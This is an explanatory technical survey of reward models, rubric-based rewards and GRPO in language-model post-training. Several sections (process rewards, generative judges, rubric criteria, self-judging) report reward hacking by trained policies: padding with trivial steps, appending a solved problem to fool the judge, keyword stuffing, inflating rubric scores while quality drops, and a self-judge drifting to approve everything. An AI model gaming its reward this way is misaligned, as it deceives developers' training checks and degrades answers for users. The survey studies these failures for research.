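The best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the curated pairs averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the strongest earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter version also beat that model, scoring 75.2. An experimental model that also trained on some of the rejected pairs, with their labels reversed, reached 88.6. Many of the public labels were therefore probably backwards. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were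 enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

Style also misleads the new models less often. RM-Bench, one of the seven benchmarks, includes hard pairs in which the worse answer is better presented. On these pairs, the old leader's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 54.0%, close to chance. The new 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 86.5%.

### How well benchmark scores predict training results

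The same model ranked first on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder replacement for the old test. The new test has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so guessing earns 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic.

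A sixth group, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. If a reward model scores "red" 2.0, "green" 1.8 and "brown" 0.5, the gap between the two right answers is small compared with the gap between either of them and "brown". Training on these scores would mostly teach the policy to answer correctly, whereas if "green" scored 0.6, training would mostly teach it to say "red".

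Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model came first with 84.1, although it scored only 66.3 on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5 but beat Skywork's model in mathematics, 89.8 to 77.6.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether these scores predict how well reward models work in best-of-n sampling and PPO. For best-of-n sampling, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 scores. The scores were less predictive for PPO, which the team used to train the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B against 17 different reward models. That version averaged 54.1 over nine tests before further training, and DPO on the same preference data raised the average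 to 60.3. PPO reached about the same level as DPO with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, and did noticeably worse only with the weakest ones.

One large exception was that some high-scoring reward models barely helped because they had started from a different model than the policy had. For example, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was a poor match for a Tülu policy, even though both descend from the same base model. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to copy the recipe of a top-ranked reward model rather than download the model itself. They also cite work showing that the spread of a reward model's scores matters, not just its accuracy, because the policy learns little from near-identical scores even when their order is right.

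*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, a higher score on RewardBench, the older benchmark, correlated with worse results after RLHF. A benchmark of this kind can rule out a bad reward model, but it is a poor guide to which of two good ones will train the better policy.

### NVIDIA's generative reward models

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) fully describes how to train and use a generative reward model. NVIDIA trained the reward model from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, an open-weight reasoning model. The reward model receives a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

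Each training pair comes with reference values for all three numbers, so a program can check the judge's output, and NVIDIA could train the judge by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward is

R = −10·F − |h₁ − g₁| − |h₂ − g₂| − |r − g_r|

where h₁, h₂ and r are the judge's two helpfulness scores and its ranking, g₁, g₂ and g_r are the reference values, and F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. A perfect judgement earns 0. If the reference scores are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge gives 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3, it earns −2. The worst possible judgement in the right format earns −13, so a broken format costs nearly as much as being wrong about everything. NVIDIA showed the judge each pair in both orders to keep it from favouring the first or second position. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, on JudgeBench (a set of difficult comparisons) and on NVIDIA's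 own test set rose steadily during training.

The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt, so comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons. NVIDIA instead arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took only 16. Each answer was compared twice, once as the first answer and once as the second, and its reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

If the judge gave both answers the same score, the ranking r broke the tie. The first answer gained 3.5 − r and the second lost the same amount. With two scores of 4 and a ranking of 2, the first answer ended at 5.5 and the second at 2.5. Oddly, this tie produces a larger gap (3 points) than untied scores of 4 and 3 (1 point).

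The judge saw only the final answer, so longer reasoning was not penalized, and the policy's reasoning grew quickly. NVIDIA responded by adjusting each response's reward according to how long its reasoning was relative to the others in its group of 16. The shortest reasoning got a weight of 1, the longest got 0, and the rest fell in between. The adjustment was the response's weight minus the group's average weight, divided by two. If the average is 0.6, the shortest gains 0.2 and the longest loses 0.3. A second term did the same for the length of the answer. The response with the shortest reasoning earned a further 0.5, as did the one with the shortest answer, but only if its quality score was in roughly the top fifth of the group. Output became 30% less verbose with no loss of accuracy.

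On Arena-Hard-V2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the finished model scored 67.7, compared with 57.8 for a Qwen3 model of similar size and 48.6 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It scored slightly below the Qwen3 model on the creative writing part. These scores reflect all of the model's training, so they don't isolate the reward model's contribution. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the judge recipe and preference data, but runs RLHF only with the policy's reasoning switched on. Including the non-reasoning mode gave slight gains on some benchmarks but made the policy significantly worse at following instructions.

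In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when that model was smaller or less capable. Reasoning judges helped, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA therefore built a larger judge from the supervised fine-tuned version of Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, and trained it on more data.

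This judge also accepts principles, which are written statements of what to value in an answer. Given several principles, it produces two scores and a ranking for each one, then an overall judgement. Only the overall scores are used as reward. The chat specialist went through several rounds of RLHF. After each round, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses on its internal chat benchmarks and collected data to target them. It could then change the principle for the next round without retraining the judge.

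The wording of the principles matters a great deal. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) found that principles a model wrote for itself barely improved its judgements, while a filtered selection improved them significantly. Principles can also be used without a generative model. *RLBFF* (2025) describes a single-score model, built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, that learns to answer yes or no to whether a response satisfies a stated principle. The reward is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so probabilities of 80% for "Yes" and 20% for "No" give a reward of about 1.39. A generative version reasons before answering, and its reward is calculated the same way.

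For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA trained a variant of the Ultra judge with a penalty on the length of its own reasoning, which reduced the compute needed for each judgement. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* explains that the judge compared every answer with one fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open-weight model from Google, instead of comparing neighbouring answers in a circle. This removes a source of noise, because an answer's score in a circle may depend on which neighbours it gets. But once the policy easily beats Gemma on most prompts, the comparison may no longer separate good answers from very good ones. The reward was the mean of the scores on the separate criteria, whereas Ultra had used the judge's overall score. Scores of 5, 3 and 4 therefore give a reward of 4, even if the judge would have given the second criterion more weight in an overall score.

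The results depend on the judge. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, where Gemini 3.1 Pro compares answers, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of the time and the older Ultra won 34.3%. On Text Arena, where people vote, Super was rated 1420 ± 12 and Ultra 1426 ± 7 after an adjustment for style. Without that adjustment, Ultra led by 32 points. NVIDIA had used its internal benchmark to track the alignment specialist's progress, so it is more likely than Text Arena to overstate the new model's quality. Still, Super has less than a quarter of Ultra's parameters, and matching it in human votes is an achievement. An Arena rating that also accounts for factual accuracy puts Super 55 points ahead. Super's Arena ratings are preliminary, based on 2,328 votes.

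### Scoring each step

All of these models judge a finished answer, whereas a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, a reward for the final answer penalizes the six good steps along with the bad one, while a process reward model can credit the first six and mark the seventh as wrong. It can also detect bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. The best-known evidence for the approach came in 2023, when OpenAI researchers trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematics solutions. It was better at picking out correct solutions than a model trained only on final results.

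DeepSeek tried process reward models for R1 but abandoned them, and its report gave three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels are unreliable and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Third, using a trained reward model makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining it to keep up takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. Checking the final answer avoided most of these problems, at least in mathematics and programming.

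*ScalePRM* (2025) describes two examples of this hacking. In one set-up, the average score of the steps made up 40% of the reward, and the policy learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. If three of five steps are correct, the average is 0.6. Adding 15 trivial correct steps raises the average to 18/20, or 0.9, and the total reward by 0.12, although the solution is no better. Another set-up divided the reward for each step by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution then earned only 0.1, so the policy put its whole solution into a single step and earned 1. Both failures occurred when the reward had no penalty related to steps.

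Step-level rewards are still used in narrower tasks, where the steps are easier to define. *SHE* (2025) applies them to judging whether products match a shopper's search, and its training takes about 1.5 times the usual resources.

### What human comparisons are still for

Meta had people make the comparisons for Llama 2. Of Skywork's 26 million pairs, at most about a million come from the stage in which people took part. The later stage used only pairs whose original labels had not come from people, so AI labels make up well over 90% of the dataset.

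The remaining human labels contribute disproportionately to the reward model's quality. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of filtering the same new data in the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had labelled added 0.9 points to the score from filtering by language models alone.

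In a separate experiment, human annotators improved the reward model much more when they had good tools. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved it by just 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had AI-written notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points for reasons unrelated to the method, so the gain from unaided annotators is hard to distinguish from zero. The language models that did the labelling are from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may need less help.

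NVIDIA uses human preferences mostly to train the judge. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the training data combined HelpSteer3 (a set of comparisons NVIDIA had published earlier), part of a public collection of votes by visitors to a chatbot comparison site, and synthetic safety examples. NVIDIA collected new preference data for Nemotron 3.5, evidently because it considered the old comparisons insufficient. The judge also replaces people in preparing data for supervised fine-tuning. For Ultra's chat examples, another model wrote several replies to each prompt and a generative reward model chose the best.

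### Does reasoning make a reward model harder to exploit?

NVIDIA chose generative models for Nemotron 3 Nano, saying that they generalize better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open single-score models on pairs of a good answer and an answer altered to exploit the reward model. Overall, the models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, but on particular tricks some chose it less than half the time. On one called "hedge stripping", a 3-billion-parameter model chose the good answer only 21% of the time. Larger models were not always better, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones. The test included no generative models, so it cannot show that they would do better.

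*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides more direct evidence. When policies were trained against judges that did not reason, they showed the pattern that Gao and colleagues had found: their scores from the training judge rose, but their scores from a stronger "gold" judge eventually fell. Reasoning judges led to substantially different results. However, the gold judge was also a language model, and a policy may learn to score well with both judges without becoming more useful to people. In a small head-to-head comparison in *SHE*, a single-score model improved a measure of classification accuracy by 0.27 points and a generative one improved it by 0.62. The difference is slim, and the comparison measured performance on shopping searches rather than resistance to reward hacking.

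Single-score models do well on fixed test pairs. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, while the best generative reward model in the same comparison, with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.9. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest effort, beat the Skywork model by 86.2 to 80.0 overall and by a wide margin on reasoning and programming, but lost on knowledge questions. Reasoning seems to help most when the judge has to work out the right answer itself. These results don't show how well either kind of model works in training, where the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

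Generative reward models can also fail badly. In the *ScalePRM* experiments, a policy learned to append a different, already solved problem to its solution. The reward model graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell close to zero. Preventing this required strict format rules, including a ban on any text after the answer. Single-score models can become more robust without any written reasoning. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training reward models on adversarial examples led to policies that an LLM judge preferred and that drifted less from their starting point.

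NVIDIA's reward models grew from 70 billion parameters to 235 billion and then 550 billion as they became generative, so any improvement could come from the reasoning, the size or the newer data. The failures that led NVIDIA to build the Ultra judge suggest that reasoning is not enough when the policy is more capable than the model grading it.

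## How are open-ended answers scored against written criteria?

NVIDIA needed preference data to train even its reasoning judges. A developer can avoid most of that work by writing down what a good answer should contain and asking a general-purpose language model whether an answer contains it. Such a list of criteria is called a rubric, or a checklist if every item is a yes-or-no question. For a request to explain opportunity cost, a rubric might require that the answer define the term correctly (weight 5), give an example (weight 3) and stay under 300 words (weight 2). If an answer meets the first and third criteria but not the second, its reward is

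(5 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7

Dividing by the total weight of the criteria keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLVR is the special case of rubric scoring with one criterion, which a program can check.

### Writing the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had OpenAI models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The models were given a reference answer and told to write 7 to 20 criteria that a judge could check without outside knowledge. They wrote an average of 7.5 per rubric. Each criterion was labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid (0.9).

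One example question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq, but correcting the acidosis too fast is risky, so the reference answer is about 150 mEq. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that recommends the full 780 mEq could still use the right formula and the patient's data and interpret the base deficit correctly. It would then score 0.38 (2.0 of the 5.3 points), because the weighted sum still counts those criteria when the dose is unsafe.

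Criteria tend to be better when the model writing them can see how answers go wrong. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares two ways to write a checklist. In one, a model works from the instruction alone. In the other, it first sees answers of varying quality and lists the ways they could fail. Training on the second kind gave better results on two of three instruction-following tests and about the same on the third. *QUBRIC* (2026) contrasts a stronger model's answer with the policy's answer, and tells the rubric writer to put specific facts into each criterion and to split any criterion that tests two things.

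Under GRPO, a criterion stops providing a training signal once every answer in a group meets it. In *RuACT* (2026), a model proposes narrower versions of such a criterion. Training keeps up to three that some but not all of the current answers meet, and these share the original criterion's weight. If every answer now gives an example of opportunity cost, a narrower criterion might require the example to name the option given up.

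### One mark or many

A judge can mark each criterion separately, with a program adding up the marks, or it can read the whole rubric and give one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues tried both, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The overall score worked better, though it is harder to see how the judge reached it. It also beat having the same judge score answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded against criteria written by physicians, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing a rubric for each one.

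A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What guided the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The rubric and the reference answer each add about 8 points on their own and 12 together. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the main HealthBench evaluation, so part of the 31% may come from learning which answers that judge scores highly. The science test has fixed answers, so it is much less exposed to this problem.

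In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) examined when it helps to score each criterion separately. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, on instructions whose constraints a program can check, so they could measure the judge's errors exactly. When the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, assessed whole answers, it accepted only 47.7% of those that met every constraint. When asked about one constraint at a time, it recognized 87.3% of those that were met. It also rejected slightly more failures, 71.7% against 66.2%. J, the gap between how often the judge accepts successes and how often it accepts failures, is the signal that training can learn from, and it rose from 0.14 to 0.59. Some of the whole-answer rejections may have been reasonable, since the judge could object to content that the program did not check.

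Averaging marks across criteria also reduces the effect of the judge's errors on the score. If errors on different criteria are independent, the variance of the average of K yes-or-no marks is at most 1/(4K), or about 0.04 for six criteria, compared with up to 0.25 for a single mark. However, averaging gives partial credit, so an answer that meets five of six requirements scores 0.83 even if the user needed all six.

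Training with a separate mark for each checklist item raised Command R7B's IFEval score from 73.9% to 84.2%, compared with 80.8% when the judge marked the whole answer at once. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the advantage disappeared (85.0% with separate marks, 85.6% with whole-answer marks), so separate marks seem to help mainly when the judge is weak. The choice of checklist mattered at least as much. In shorter runs with the 20-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 75.1% with checklists written by the starting policy, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% when the true constraints served as the checklist.

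### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* tests its title on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write checklists for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot users. For each instruction, the policy wrote two answers. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, 25 times over, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item, they averaged its result (0 or 100) with the judge's score. They then kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO. For comparison, they let other scorers choose the preferred answers:

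| Scorer | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model (8B) | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

The checklist did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions. It also raised the average IFEval score by 1.3 points, while both reward models lowered it. Skywork's reward model did better than the checklist on the two general chat benchmarks, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for following instructions but not for general chat. Both reward models also predate Skywork's 2025 series. Grading with the checklist took about four days on eight H100 processors,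 though using five scores per item instead of 25 kept much of the benefit in less than half the time.

### The policy as its own judge

A separate judge takes up memory and computing time, and a developer training its best model may have no stronger one to use. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a policy that judges itself. For writing and other open-ended requests, K2 generates several answers, and a copy acting as critic compares them in pairs and ranks them. The critic works from three sets of criteria:

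- core criteria, which cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery;
- prescriptive rules against known tricks, such as opening with praise for the question or explaining why the answer is good;
- criteria that Moonshot's staff wrote for particular kinds of request.

The critic may weigh most of these criteria against its own judgement. It still depends on preference data, because Moonshot trained it to judge answers using a mix of public and in-house preference datasets during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic on rollouts from tasks with checkable answers, so that its judgements would improve along with the policy.

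For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces single-score reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a generative reward model. DeepSeek prepared the reinforcement learning data with rubrics and trains the policy by reinforcement learning to judge as well as to answer, so the policy can use the reasoning it learned for solving problems when it grades. DeepSeek says that this gives robust scores and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, but does not compare it with a separate judge in its description of the method.

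When the policy and the judge share weights, an update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, whereas with a separate judge the policy can raise its reward only by changing its answers. In an unprotected shared-weights run by Dash and colleagues, the judge drifted towards saying yes to almost everything, and the policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Self-judging may help little even without drift. When they used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, the score ended at 73.8%.

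Three measures stabilized the training. The model voted several times on each criterion. It also trained as a judge, on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers where the votes were clear. A penalty discouraged yes votes on answers that had failed overall. With eight votes per criterion, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Training with the external 120-billion-parameter judge had raised the score to 85.0%, but over 500 steps, so the two results are not directly comparable. The experiment also covered only one small model and one kind of task. K2's design has some protection against the same failure, since a critic that ranks answers against each other cannot raise all their scores at once.

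### Checks taken from a reference text

Open-ended answers can also be scored without a judge during training. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVRR, a method in which a language model reads good reference answers before training and extracts features that a program can check. For content, the model lists the key points an answer must address, then picks keywords of one or two words for each point from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the text. For style, it writes short Python functions that test properties such as length and formatting, and gives each function a weight. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

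The content score depends on the order of the keywords as well as their presence. For each key point, the program finds the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in the reference and the answer, then divides its length by the number of keyword occurrences in whichever text has more. Suppose the reference has "scarcity", "choice" and "next best". An answer with "scarcity" followed by "next best" matches two of three keywords and scores 0.67. An answer that contains that pair five times has ten keyword occurrences but still matches only two, so it scores 0.2.

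Without this detail, when the reward was only the share of keywords present, the policy wrote very long answers to cover them all, and its average over five instruction-following and chat benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The check still does not verify whether a sentence containing the right keywords is true.

Since the method needs reference answers, the obvious alternative is to fine-tune on them directly. The same five-benchmark average allows a comparison, with GPT-4o-mini writing the references in every case:

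| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Skywork reward model, 10,000 prompts | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini with rubrics, 10,000 prompts | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| RLVRR, 10,000 prompts | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR clearly beats fine-tuning on the same number of prompts. Its lead over fine-tuning on ten times as many prompts is small, and the larger fine-tuning set did slightly better on FollowBench at both model sizes. RLVRR also used three references per prompt, though the smaller model still averaged 30.7 with one. The smaller model also kept its other skills, which is a more convincing advantage. On four tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it averaged 70.0 after RLVRR and 66.6 after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples. Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning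 makes a model memorize whole texts, while RLVRR leaves it free to choose the wording. The checks added only 0.7% to the time of each training step, compared with 8.3% for the reward model.

### What the criteria leave out

A rubric rewards only what its writer thought to list, and it is much easier to require that an answer mention a side effect than to write a criterion for good judgement about what to omit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a policy that beat its starting model on rubric score but lost to it when strong judges compared their answers without a rubric. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. Applying the rubric more accurately would not have solved this, because the rubric did not cover the qualities that declined.

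*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same split in clinical consultations. Training raised coverage of the listed content by 5 points but lowered appropriateness by 28 points on criteria held out of training. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs, and a GPT-5.6 model preferred them in nearly all. The likely cause is that the score adds up marks across criteria, so an extra sentence can earn a mark but rarely loses one.

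A related worry is that the policy learns the judge's preferences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this as the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. In its clinical experiment, a judge related to the training judge measured a smaller loss of quality than unrelated judges did, so testing with a similar judge can hide the problem. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges also sometimes give credit for empty assurances. The wording of the criteria can also introduce bias. Moonshot acknowledges that K2's criteria favour direct answers and penalize hedging, so the model may sound more certain than it should.

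Defenders of rubrics reply that the alternatives have the same faults or worse. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a blog post, argues that applying an incomplete set of criteria consistently is better than having no systematic scoring, and notes that K2 led a creative-writing leaderboard at the time. In July 2025, K2 also ranked first among open-weight models and fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, based on more than 3,000 blind user votes. That ranking reflects all of K2's training, so it is weak evidence for the rubrics in particular.

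More direct evidence that criteria bring a judge closer to human opinion comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who took about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, paired an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately altered version, and asked judges of several sizes to score both. With a rubric, judges of every size picked the approved answer more often, and small judges gained most. However, spotting a planted fault is probably easier than choosing between two ordinary answers. Even with criteria, a general-purpose judge is not the best available predictor of what people prefer. On the human-labelled comparisons of the original RewardBench, checklist scores agreed with the labels 80.7% of the time on difficult chat and 71.4% on safety, while Skywork's reward model agreed 89.9% and 93.0% of the time.

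Another remedy is to add the missing criteria. In early runs for the checklist study, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers gave every checklist an extra item, at full weight, requiring a direct response in a suitable tone without off-topic material. Anticipating such failures is harder than correcting them once they appear. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%, and they suspect that predicting a model's most important mistakes often takes human expertise. *MetaRubric* describes how to avoid the need for such predictions by revising the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors.

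## How does a reward change the model's weights?

A program, a reward model and a judge with a rubric each give the training algorithm one number per rollout. In supervised fine-tuning, the algorithm uses calculus to compute how a small change in each weight would change the loss. It can't do this directly with the result of a unit test, which is only a pass or a fail, because no smooth formula connects that result to the weights.

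The policy gradient avoids the problem by differentiating the probabilities of answers instead of their rewards. The average reward on a prompt x is the sum, over every possible answer y, of its probability times its reward:

J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y)

The weights affect the probabilities but not the reward that a given answer earns. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Because ∇ log π = ∇π / π, the gradient of J is

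∇J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

This is an average over the policy's own answers, so a sample of rollouts gives an estimate of it. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so each rollout contributes

A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

Here A is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline, and it replaces the raw reward. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average direction of the update, because the probabilities of all answers sum to 1 and cannot all rise, but it makes the estimate of that direction less noisy. If rewards ranged from 9 to 10, raw rewards would raise the probability of every sampled answer, including the worst, and the differences between answers would emerge only after many samples. This basic algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and both PPO and GRPO build on it.

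The network's last layer gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the policy picks the third in a rollout with an advantage of 1. The gradient for the three scores is then −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8. Changing the scores by a tenth of these amounts raises the third token's probability from 20% to 22%. With an advantage of −1, the signs flip. Training changes the scores by changing the weights, so the software works backwards through the network to find how each weight affects the scores.

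### GRPO

The remaining choice is the baseline. PPO takes it from a value model, which is usually about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

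Suppose a group has 8 rollouts, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If 2 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If 7 are correct, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each correct rollout gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

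GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, regardless of its importance to the answer. In exchange, as Lambert notes, it needs one fewer large model in memory. However, teams usually sample far more answers per prompt than with PPO, because the baseline comes only from comparing answers within the group. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a trained reward model. The trained model reached 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH, ahead of every open model up to 70 billion parameters in DeepSeek's comparison.

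### Difficulty and the spread of rewards

How much a prompt changes the weights depends on its mix of correct and wrong answers. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with rewards of 0 and 1, one GRPO step on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and the wrong answers. If k of the group's G answers are correct, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) / G, which is largest when half the answers are correct and 0 when all are correct or all are wrong.

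The result also clears up a common misunderstanding. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that dividing by the standard deviation gives the largest advantages to prompts that are almost decided. That is true of single rollouts, such as the one at −2.65, but the prompt's total effect is still smaller than an evenly split prompt's. The division only narrows the gap. Without it, the effect would depend on the square of the standard deviation. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, go the other way and divide by the mean absolute deviation, which gives every mixed group the same weight:

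| Correct out of 8 | Standard deviation (GRPO) | No division | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

None of the three choices gives a training signal for the top row, and rollouts take a lot of compute, so developers filter prompts by difficulty. For *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax had a strong reasoning model try each mathematics problem ten times and kept the nearly 50,000 problems with a pass rate above 0 and below 0.9. NVIDIA measured the difficulty of Nemotron 3.5's agent tasks with the checkpoint that training would start from, which matters because a task's difficulty depends on the policy attempting it.

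It also changes as the policy improves, so a fixed pool of problems gradually becomes less useful. Faro and colleagues replaced the pool with programs that generate new puzzles during training. They preferred difficulty levels at which the policy sometimes succeeds but often fails. Their priority score for a puzzle is 1 minus the success rate, or 0 if every attempt fails, so 2 successes out of 8 give 0.75 and 7 give 0.125. On one task, a long run with this method reached 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the baselines. The method needs tasks that a program can both generate and check, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

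Filtering during training can remove hard prompts that the policy sometimes solves. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight responses will contain only failures, and the filter will discard them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this confines training to problems of medium difficulty, and proposes adapting the sampling to each prompt instead of using one group size for all.

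### Four repairs

GRPO inherits another part of PPO. To use hardware efficiently, teams sample a large batch of rollouts and split it into several smaller batches, each of which produces an update. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the remaining rollouts. GRPO therefore weights each token by the ratio

w = π(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the rollout. The full objective, leaving out the KL penalty, is

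(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min( w · Aᵢ, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ )

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i and clip keeps w between the two limits. Once a token with a positive advantage passes 1 + ε, or one with a negative advantage falls below 1 − ε, it drops out of the update. Four widely used variants each change part of this formula.

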